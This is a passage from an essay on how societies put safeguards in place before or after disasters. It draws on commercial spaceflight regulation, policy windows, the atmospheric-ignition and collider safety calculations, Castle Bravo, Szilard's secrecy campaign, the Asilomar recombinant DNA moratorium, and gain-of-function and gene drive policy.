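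The law also had a gap that let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research with very little control, and Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors. Some of the 17 cases came from those tablets. In October 1962, Congress tightened the rules on experimental drugs and began requiring companies to show that new drugs worked.

### A law that waits for an injury

Under American law, safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft generally have to wait for an accident or a near miss. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from issuing most such rules, except for a design feature or operating practice that has already caused a serious or fatal injury on a licensed or permitted commercial human flight, or contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of one. The FAA can still regulate to protect people on the ground. Passengers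 must receive written notice that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

Supporters call this a learning period. They draw on the prediction half of the Collingridge dilemma, arguing that with so few flights, regulators would be guessing, and a bad rule might lock in a bad design. Passengers also choose the risk, unlike people who live near a reactor. However, governments have been flying people into space since 1961 and have learned a good deal from fatal accidents, so regulators would have some evidence to work from.

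The learning period continued even after a fatal accident. In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up during a test flight over California, killing the co-pilot and badly injuring the pilot. The accident allowed the FAA to write a narrow rule about its cause, but not a general safety code. The next year Congress extended the learning period to 2023. After several short extensions, the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 moved the expiry date to 1 January 2028.

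### Policy windows

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why some disasters lead to laws and others do not. He described three mostly independent "streams". In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem, perhaps because of an accident or a worrying statistic. In the second, specialists work out proposals, often for years before anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, including the public mood, elections and pressure from interest groups. A major change becomes likely when all three come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so a lot depends on "policy entrepreneurs", who have a proposal ready and push it when the chance comes.

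The disasters that preceded the steamboat law of 1838 and the drug law of 1938 mostly led Congress to act on existing proposals. The Franklin Institute had recommended steamboat rules before the *Moselle* exploded, and the drug bill was five years old when Congress passed it. The Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings also changed what the drug bill proposed.

Kingdon's account also gives a reason to doubt that new rules require serious harm first. A policy window can open because of an election or a change in the national mood. Some open on a schedule, when a law or a budget comes up for renewal. The end of the spaceflight restriction in 2028 is a scheduled window.

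The model's weakness is that it explains events more easily than it predicts them. From 1840 to 1852, steamboat disasters kept happening and Congress had a detailed list of remedies. The model implies that political conditions must have been unfavorable, but without a separate way to measure those conditions, this is close to saying that Congress did not act because it was not ready to.

### Whether warning shots bring action

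The AI executive in Stuart Russell's story was counting on a disaster to make new rules possible. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) gives some idea of how reliably disasters do this. It lists 12 events or kinds of event that campaigners used to argue for policies on technologies other than AI, along with the harm each caused and the policies that followed.

The size of the harm is a poor predictor of the response. AI Impacts connects a sharp rise in European opposition to genetically modified crops between 1996 and 1999, followed by national bans, to mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep. Neither had much to do with such crops, and Dolly hurt nobody. COVID-19 killed millions of people and may have come from a laboratory, but by the end of 2023 AI Impacts could find no significant change in policy on research that makes viruses more dangerous. A US executive order restricted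 funding for such research in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began.

Some responses were aimed closely at the problem. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 led to a 1990 American law that phased in double hulls for tankers. But the list can't show how often warning shots work, because it probably leaves out events that nobody managed to use.

International agreements are harder to reach because several governments have to act together. Governments concluded two treaties on nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The earlier accident at Three Mile Island had led to no treaties. The Fukushima accident in 2011 had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

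Disease outbreaks have also only sometimes led to new rules. The SARS outbreak of 2003 helped prompt the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations. The 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa led to many calls for better coordination but no new binding agreement. COVID-19 led to a new treaty, the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement of 2025. It took more than three years to negotiate, and the United States stayed out. The agreement has no direct means of enforcement and left the terms for sharing dangerous pathogens to later talks.

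Five conditions seem to separate the fast responses from the slow or weak ones:

- a trusted international body with technical experts already existed
- the cause was clear
- the damage crossed borders
- the main governments had reasons to cooperate
- somebody had a workable solution ready

Chernobyl met all five conditions. Fallout over Europe was traceable to a single reactor, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could draft treaties that both sides of the Cold War would accept. COVID-19 met some of the conditions very well, since it reached every country and the World Health Organization already existed. But governments argued about where the virus came from, and relations between the United States and China were bad. Countries also agreed quickly after the discovery of the ozone hole, building on work diplomats had already done.

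These conditions are plausible, but they come from a handful of famous cases, and nobody has tested them on others. They also overlap, since a clear cause makes it easier for governments to agree. They suggest that even a big disaster will not bring action by itself, because most of the conditions have to be in place beforehand. A disaster is also not always necessary, since governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 without waiting for a catastrophe in either place.

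## Calculating a danger before the first trial

Anyone who wants a safeguard before the first disaster needs other evidence that the danger is real. For the largest hazards, that evidence may have to be a calculation, because a failed trial would do too much harm. Engineers have used calculations to help decide where to build reactors, chemists to get early warning of damage to the ozone layer, and physicists to judge whether an experiment might destroy the world. Such a calculation protects people only if it is right and if a result showing danger would lead somebody to cancel or change the experiment.

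### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

Light atomic nuclei release energy when they fuse. During the Second World War, physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, asked whether an explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. If each reaction heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, fusion could spread through the whole atmosphere.

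The best-known answer is a report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, who compared the energy that hot air would gain and lose. Fusion adds energy to the air. The air loses energy because its electrons give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei, and that radiation escapes through the transparent air around it. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss at some temperature, so they calculated both over a range of temperatures and looked for a point where the two were equal.

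Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one version, two nuclei reacted almost every time they touched. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their finding that losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains".

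The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at a little over 100 billion degrees the energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far bigger than anything then planned. Radiation in a large ball of hot air would also have widened the margin by hitting hot electrons on its way out and carrying off still more of their energy.

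Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed a distant possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They asked for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The report is dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first atomic test, called Trinity, so nobody could have relied on it to conclude beforehand that Trinity was safe. Physicists had certainly discussed the problem before the test, and Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report on it in 1943. It is unclear how closely the wartime argument resembled the later one. In October 1945 Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because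 before Trinity they had to extrapolate further from the known facts.

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a runaway fusion reaction. Igniting the oceans would take about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. The fear of igniting the atmosphere was therefore unfounded, but the only known precaution was to calculate the risk, which took little effort.

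### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), questions about its safety spread through the media after the physicist Frank Wilczek commented that it might produce "strangelets", although he called a disaster "not plausible".

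A strangelet is a hypothetical clump of matter containing a third type of quark in addition to the two in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and had a negative charge, one might attract nuclei and convert them into the same kind of matter until it had converted the whole Earth. People also worried that a collision might create a black hole, or shift empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread outward at the speed of light.

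Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review these possibilities. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* they concluded that well-established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. They also examined a separate argument that Piet Hut and Martin Rees had used in 1983. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for 4.5 billion years, some with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago.

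However, a cosmic ray hits something that is almost standing still, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and may pass through the Moon without reacting. Two beams that meet head-on can leave much slower debris, which is more likely to react. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* tries to avoid this problem by considering cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Any strangelets made in these collisions would slow down, end up in newly forming stars and destroy them. The paper uses the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate that the risk from RHIC was below two in a billion per year.

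That calculation depends on many assumptions about strangelets, which nobody has observed. The group admitted that someone could always invent a special hypothesis to defeat it. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent described several ways such limits could fail, though none of them affected the theoretical case against strangelets.

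The safety case also contained a subtler mistake. Nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, so we can't tell from its survival whether the universe is safe or people have been lucky in a dangerous one. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005 and, after correcting for it, calculated a limit of one in a trillion per year. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) notes that RHIC had by then operated for five years with this mistake in its safety case.

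Kent objected mainly to how physicists interpreted the numbers. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he stressed that the numbers were upper limits and that the true risk might well be zero. But anyone who relies on a limit alone should be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is that high. The exploding-star limit for RHIC's planned ten years was two in 100 million. With six billion people then alive, that meant 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious of the Brookhaven reviewers' limits, about one in 100,000, meant 60,000 expected deaths.

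The exploding-star group also wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year periods. If the risk in each period were at the limit of two in 100 million, the chance of destroying the Earth over that time would be about 63 percent.

Kent suggested a much stricter standard, based on British rules for radioactive waste. Those rules kept the risk of an event that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. The equivalent limit for an event that would kill everyone on Earth is about one in a thousand trillion per year. Kent acknowledged that this calculation leaves out the benefits of the research, and the physicist who led the exploding-star group called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the number of people on Earth. Kent's arithmetic is a strong argument against relying on the limits alone, but it does not affect the theoretical case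 for safety.

A similar debate preceded the 2008 start of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, though this time people worried mostly about black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues again relied on cosmic rays, and added that any tiny black hole should evaporate before it reached the detector walls. They also had measurements from running RHIC, a smaller collider, which made dangerous strangelets look even less likely at the LHC.

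### When the argument itself is wrong

Ord and colleagues raised a more general objection. A safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, but the argument might be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second is the same product for an unsound argument.

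Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a risk of one in a million. This makes the total risk about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

These numbers are invented, but one in a thousand is not a high error rate. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong roughly 1 to 2 percent of the time. The exploding-star calculation had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere. The problem is worst when the calculated risk is smallest. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists had published no odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but Michelangelo Mangano, one of CERN's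 reviewers, gave a figure of less than one in 10^40 at a conference, which is lower than the chance of error in any human argument.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. If the risk is one in a billion whether or not the argument is right, the total risk is one in a billion, however likely a mistake is. Correcting a flaw can even lower the estimated danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom fixed the cosmic-ray argument, the maximum risk it allowed was lower than before. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody knows what figure to use, but they think a very low one needs its own justification. In their example, society accepts up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no argument for that much confidence.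 A defender of the LHC could reply that the disasters were speculative, so a flaw in the safety argument would give little reason to expect one.

Critics also worried that this reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil could not plausibly end the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

Their most practical suggestion is to use several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, both will fail only one time in a million. Mangano and the physicist Steven Giddings did something similar for black holes. They argued that black holes would evaporate, and that any that didn't would be unlikely to lose their electric charge. The Earth would have trapped charged black holes made by cosmic rays, so its survival would be evidence that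 they are harmless. If both arguments failed, the survival of dense, old stars would still rule out black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly. But real arguments are rarely fully independent. Kent noted that RHIC's cosmic-ray limits depended partly on theory, so a mistake in the theory could undermine both the theoretical and the cosmic-ray arguments.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with a force of 15 megatons, though its planners had estimated six, according to Pierce's *It's the 70th Anniversary of the Castle Bravo Nuclear Test* (2024). Radioactive dust fell on inhabited islands more than 100 miles away.

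The usual explanation for the high yield is that the designers overlooked a reaction in the bomb's fuel. Lithium comes in two main forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but supposedly treated lithium-7 as almost inert. In fact, fast neutrons also turn lithium-7 into tritium. Ord and colleagues use this story as their main example of a model that left something out.

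Lithium-7 probably doesn't explain why the 1954 Castle Bravo test was so much more powerful than predicted. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern calculations at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, show only a small contribution from lithium-7. Scientists at Livermore got similar results with their own codes. The lithium-7 explanation was plausible because the Los Alamos estimate of how readily lithium-7 makes tritium rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other error, perhaps in how the designers modelled materials under extreme pressure, and think the real cause may never be known.

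People were hurt mainly because the fallout forecast was wrong, not because of the yield. Kunkle and Ristvet's *Castle Bravo* (2013) shows that the designers had calculated before the test that 15 megatons was possible, and that the scientists in charge had planned for at least that much when deciding how far away to keep their own people. The planners expected dangerous dust to come from a column about 15 miles wide, and thought that whatever rose into the stratosphere would stay there long enough to become fairly harmless. Instead, large particles fell quickly from a cloud about 100 miles across. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the islands would have been contaminated even at the expected yield.

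The planners added safety margins. They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of 6, included smaller particles than earlier studies had, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. These margins were not enough because the planners applied them to a model with the wrong source. By contrast, the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition could exaggerate the fusion rate and still compare it directly with the losses.

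An earlier test had also misled them. Before a 10-megaton explosion in 1952, the task force evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll because nobody knew what the fallout would do. Afterwards they found no contamination there and could account for only about 5 percent of the debris, which seemed to support the idea that the stratosphere trapped the debris. In 1954 they did not evacuate the people of Rongelap, east of Bikini.

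Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of overexposed islanders at about 665. *The Bravo Accident* gives a narrower count of people with significant exposure: 239 Marshallese, 28 American servicemen and 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the fishermen died. If the harm is defined as fallout injuring people outside a test site, the forecast was an anticipatory safeguard that failed.

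### Who could have stopped the work

The people who checked for atmospheric ignition were also building the bomb. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the odds of catastrophe were above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could not see where the figure came from, since the 1946 report contains no probability. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". If Compton's account is right, the test could have been stopped, but only if the bomb's makers had themselves calculated that the risk was too high.

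Brookhaven's reviewers had no agreed threshold for acceptable risk. In their first version they wrote that even a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew this and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Kent understood that the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original version, and knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again. At CERN, four of the five people who wrote the 2008 review worked for the laboratory. They had no reason to be reckless, since they would have died with everyone else if they were wrong, but they could still have made an honest mistake.

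At Bikini, a bad forecast could delay a test, and suitable weather came only a few days a month. The forecast worsened at midnight before the Bravo test, and the task force moved its ships 50 miles further out. It then went ahead without moving the islanders, who had no say in the decision.

Kent wanted governments to agree on acceptable risks in advance and to include experts with no stake in the experiment. Ord and colleagues proposed a separate "red team" to find flaws. A red team at Bikini could have examined a report from Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft sampling the 1952 cloud. In July 1953 he reported possible fallout from the cloud's stratospheric top. The planners thought that dust from such a height would take more than 12 hours to land and would no longer be dangerous, so they treated his report as mainly of academic interest.

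## Researchers who held back work until precautions existed

Scientists can use a calculation to clear an experiment in advance only if they understand the danger well enough to put numbers on it. Some nuclear physicists and biologists who could not do that kept their results secret or postponed experiments. A moratorium, an agreed and usually temporary halt to an activity, needs no equipment and can start at once, but one capable group can undermine it by continuing the work.

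### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. If a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, each could do the same to another atom, and the energy released would grow quickly. He patented the idea and asked the British government to keep the patent secret. The War Office refused, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936.

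Szilard also suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic about the idea, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Nobody yet knew whether the split released more neutrons. He wanted physicists to agree on secrecy before anyone found out, but Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative. For Fermi that meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, and for Szilard it meant assuming there would be one and taking precautions.

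On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, and promised a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable came for almost two months. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did and did not mention secrecy, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had found the same thing. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

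Under the plan that Szilard's friends cabled to Paris on 31 March, physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt proved who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a Washington group working on the same problem promised support. Niels Bohr agreed, although he doubted that the secrecy would last. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important American physics paper, was also part of the plan.

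Joliot refused to join the pact. He believed in open science, and his group strongly doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If they lost the race to publish, they might also lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history, blames the refusal on a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart writes that a news agency made things worse with a press release wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already published the French discovery.

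On 22 April the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

Szilard tried again in 1940, with more success. He held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but he agreed when George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the Columbia group, eventually asked him too. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that a reactor could make a new element, later named plutonium, that would be suitable for bombs.

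The government did not help, and a navy admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. That June two Berkeley scientists published the first step in Turner's process because they had not noticed its connection with fission. Their paper brought protests from as far away as Britain. The physicist Gregory Breit then persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee he ran. The committee circulated sensitive papers privately and promised authors eventual publication with the original date. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, more than a year before the United States entered the war.

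Szilard's campaign did well in surveys of foresight, but it aimed only to stop Nazi Germany from getting the bomb first. Szilard also helped persuade the American government to support fission research. Germany never built a bomb, and secrecy may have contributed. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks that Fermi's unpublished figure for carbon might have corrected them. However, the mistake was their own, and Germany gave the project far fewer resources than the Americans did. The secrecy also tipped off the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

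### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to other DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 can cause tumours in laboratory animals. The biologist Robert Pollack worried that the bacteria might escape and carry tumour genes into people. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a summer school in Sicily that year where Berg and about eighty others discussed the hazards. Berg decided not to put the DNA into bacteria.

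In 1973 it became much easier to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found a way to insert almost any gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy asked Berg to lead a committee. By then other laboratories were requesting plasmids, some for the same kind of experiment he had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg said later, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*.

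On 26 July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria

It also advised caution about inserting other animal DNA, which might contain hidden viruses. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the moratorium and calls it the first voluntary one in the history of science.

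The pause was meant to last until an international conference could assess the risks. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in February 1975, along with lawyers and journalists. They decided that most of the work could go ahead with the right precautions. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that scientists should treat containment as an essential part of designing an experiment and match its strength as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

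### How the containment rules worked

The Asilomar statement described four levels of physical containment. At the lowest, scientists wore laboratory coats, disinfected contaminated materials promptly, and did not eat or smoke at the bench. The next level banned sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth and required a safety cabinet for work that might create a spray. At the third, workers wore gloves when handling infectious material, and fans kept the air pressure lower than outside so that air leaked in. The highest level added airlocks, showers, changes of clothing, and treatment of all air and waste leaving the laboratory.

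In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued detailed guidelines with four similar levels called P1 to P4. Anyone who wanted NIH money had to follow the guidelines.

Physical barriers depend on people using them properly, so the scientists at Asilomar put more trust in biological ones. They wanted bacteria that would die outside the laboratory and plasmids that could not easily move into other bacteria. The NIH set three levels of biological containment. EK1 meant K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown for decades. EK2 meant a weakened version in which, according to laboratory tests, no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA under natural conditions. For EK3, tests in animals and other realistic settings had to confirm the result.

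A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria. If a scientist spilled that much of a culture that met the EK2 standard, about ten cells could pass on the inserted DNA. With ordinary bacteria, far more might.

Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama made the first EK2 strain, which he named χ1776 after the American bicentennial. It needed diaminopimelic acid, a cell-wall building block that is scarce in the human gut, and burst when it grew without the acid. It also needed a supply of an ingredient of DNA, and bile salts killed it. Designing it took longer than people at Asilomar had expected. An earlier version survived without the acid by making a slimy coat, so Curtiss had to remove its ability to make the coat.

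The guidelines combined the two kinds of containment. For experiments that put random fragments of an organism's DNA into *E. coli*, the main pairings were as follows.

| Source of the DNA | Asilomar, 1975 | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | Minimal | P1 with EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | Low, with the safest available host | P2 with EK2 |
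| Mammals other than primates | Moderate, with a weakened host | P3 with EK2 |
| Primates | Moderate, with a weakened host | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |

Genes that bacteria already swap in nature were unlikely to produce anything new. Primate DNA needed the strictest containment because a virus hidden in it would be more likely to infect people. As the last row shows, a laboratory could make up for a weaker biological barrier with a stronger physical one. Scientists could also use less containment once they had purified a fragment and knew it was harmless.

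The Asilomar statement still put off work with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, with toxin genes, and with more than 10 litres of bacteria that might make something harmful. The NIH also banned deliberate release into the environment.

The formal moratorium lasted only seven months, but scientists who wanted to clone mammalian genes had to wait nearly two years after Asilomar for an EK2 host. In early 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the public didn't hear about the breach until months later.

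### How tests relaxed the rules

Berg and colleagues had written that protection should be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved. They also listed unanswered questions, including whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab and whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Molecular biologists didn't usually study such questions, so the group asked specialists in infection and ecology for help.

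The answers were reassuring. When volunteers swallowed K-12, it usually disappeared from the gut within days. In June 1977, specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding random pieces of DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. That year biologists also discovered that many animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so most of these genes would not work in bacteria.

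The NIH also tested the original fear directly. In a P4 laboratory, its scientists put DNA from polyoma, a virus that easily infects mice, into weakened *E. coli* and gave mice the living bacteria by mouth and by injection. None of those mice became infected. Critics pointed out that some other forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice when injected, though far less readily than the virus itself.

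The NIH loosened its guidelines in January 1979 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most experiments with *E. coli* K-12 needed little more than ordinary good practice. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that by 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research. Revising the rules in this way is close to what David Collingridge recommended for technologies whose effects nobody can predict. The initial rules could be wrong without doing lasting damage, because scientists were looking for the evidence needed to correct them.

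### Was the danger real?

James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it. He, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the Asilomar statement. The microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that natural bacteria would outcompete those burdened with foreign genes, and the tests mostly supported him. Nobody has traced a disease outbreak to the kind of bacteria that worried Berg's committee. The moratorium therefore looks like a false alarm for most experiments in E. coli K-12.

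But nobody could have known this in 1974 without doing the tests, and the precautions gave scientists time to do them. The delays were modest, a few months for some work and two or three years for other work. Better laboratory habits would have been useful anyway, since scientists from other fields were starting to handle tumour viruses with little training. Berg later counted this among the most important results of Asilomar.

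The more general fear, that inserting a gene could make a germ more dangerous, had a real basis. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added a single immune-system gene to mousepox, hoping to make mice infertile. Instead, the altered virus killed mice, including many that had been vaccinated against mousepox. The moratorium was therefore a reasonable response to a real danger, although the bacteria it first covered mostly did not pose that danger. I would not count it as a proven case of preventing harm.

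### What Asilomar left out

The organisers explicitly kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, although the public was already worried about both. In their defence, they had to get about 150 independent-minded scientists to agree within a few days, and they might well have failed with a longer one. A treaty banning biological weapons was also about to come into force.

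The Soviet Union had signed that treaty, but in the 1970s it secretly set up a huge weapons programme that used genetic engineering, among other things, to make germs resistant to antibiotics, one of the experiments the 1974 letter had asked scientists to put off. The physical and biological barriers were designed to prevent accidents and could not stop people who wanted to make a dangerous germ. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that natural organisms still make better weapons than artificial ones, so the omission may have mattered less.

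Critics also complained, with some justification, that scientists were judging their own work. The people at Asilomar wanted to get back to their experiments, and many hoped self-regulation would keep Congress from stepping in. Most were not experts on how diseases spread. But they were the only people who had noticed the problem, and they stopped work that could have made them famous.

Outsiders later gained more influence over the rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents studied them. The panel let the work go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. People with no stake in the research had reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, which is some evidence that the scientists' own rules were not badly biased. In 1978 the government added more non-scientists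 to the NIH's advisory committee.

### Influenza, gene drives and edited babies

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found ways to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work. The pause lasted a year, and researchers seem to have kept to it. But the two groups had already finished their key experiments, and journals published both papers during the pause. Researchers resumed the work once governments had clarified their rules.

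The American government has repeatedly changed its policy since. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza and two dangerous coronaviruses more harmful or easier to spread. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and reviewed risky projects one at a time instead. In May 2025 it suspended funding again.

The policy that followed on 20 July covers all microbes, not just a list of the most dangerous ones (United States Government, 2026). It bars federal funding for research that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven results, such as making a microbe spread more easily or recreating an extinct one. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Privately funded laboratories can mostly continue such research, although the government is considering further rules for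 them.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology thinks the funding ban's broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. A funding ban can stop work very effectively, including work that people would have wanted to continue.

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animal. In 2014 Kevin Esvelt, George Church and colleagues at Harvard pointed out that CRISPR, then a new gene-editing tool, would make gene drives much easier to build, and they proposed safeguards before building one in an animal. Within months, two biologists in San Diego, working independently of the Harvard group, had built one in fruit flies.

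In August 2015 the San Diego pair, the Harvard group and others recommended at least two independent barriers for every gene drive experiment. A laboratory might keep the cutting enzyme on a separate piece of DNA, so that the drive could not spread by itself, and work in a place where escaped insects could not survive or find mates. The scientists agreed on these precautions while only a few laboratories were involved, though they did not stop anyone from building a gene drive. No engineered gene drive is yet known to have been released into the wild.

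The clearest failure is the attempt to hold back heritable genome editing, which makes changes to embryos that future generations would inherit. *Trust in Science* notes that the attempt followed the Asilomar pattern of informal talks, a published letter and then a conference. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to make edited babies until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed that it was acceptable.

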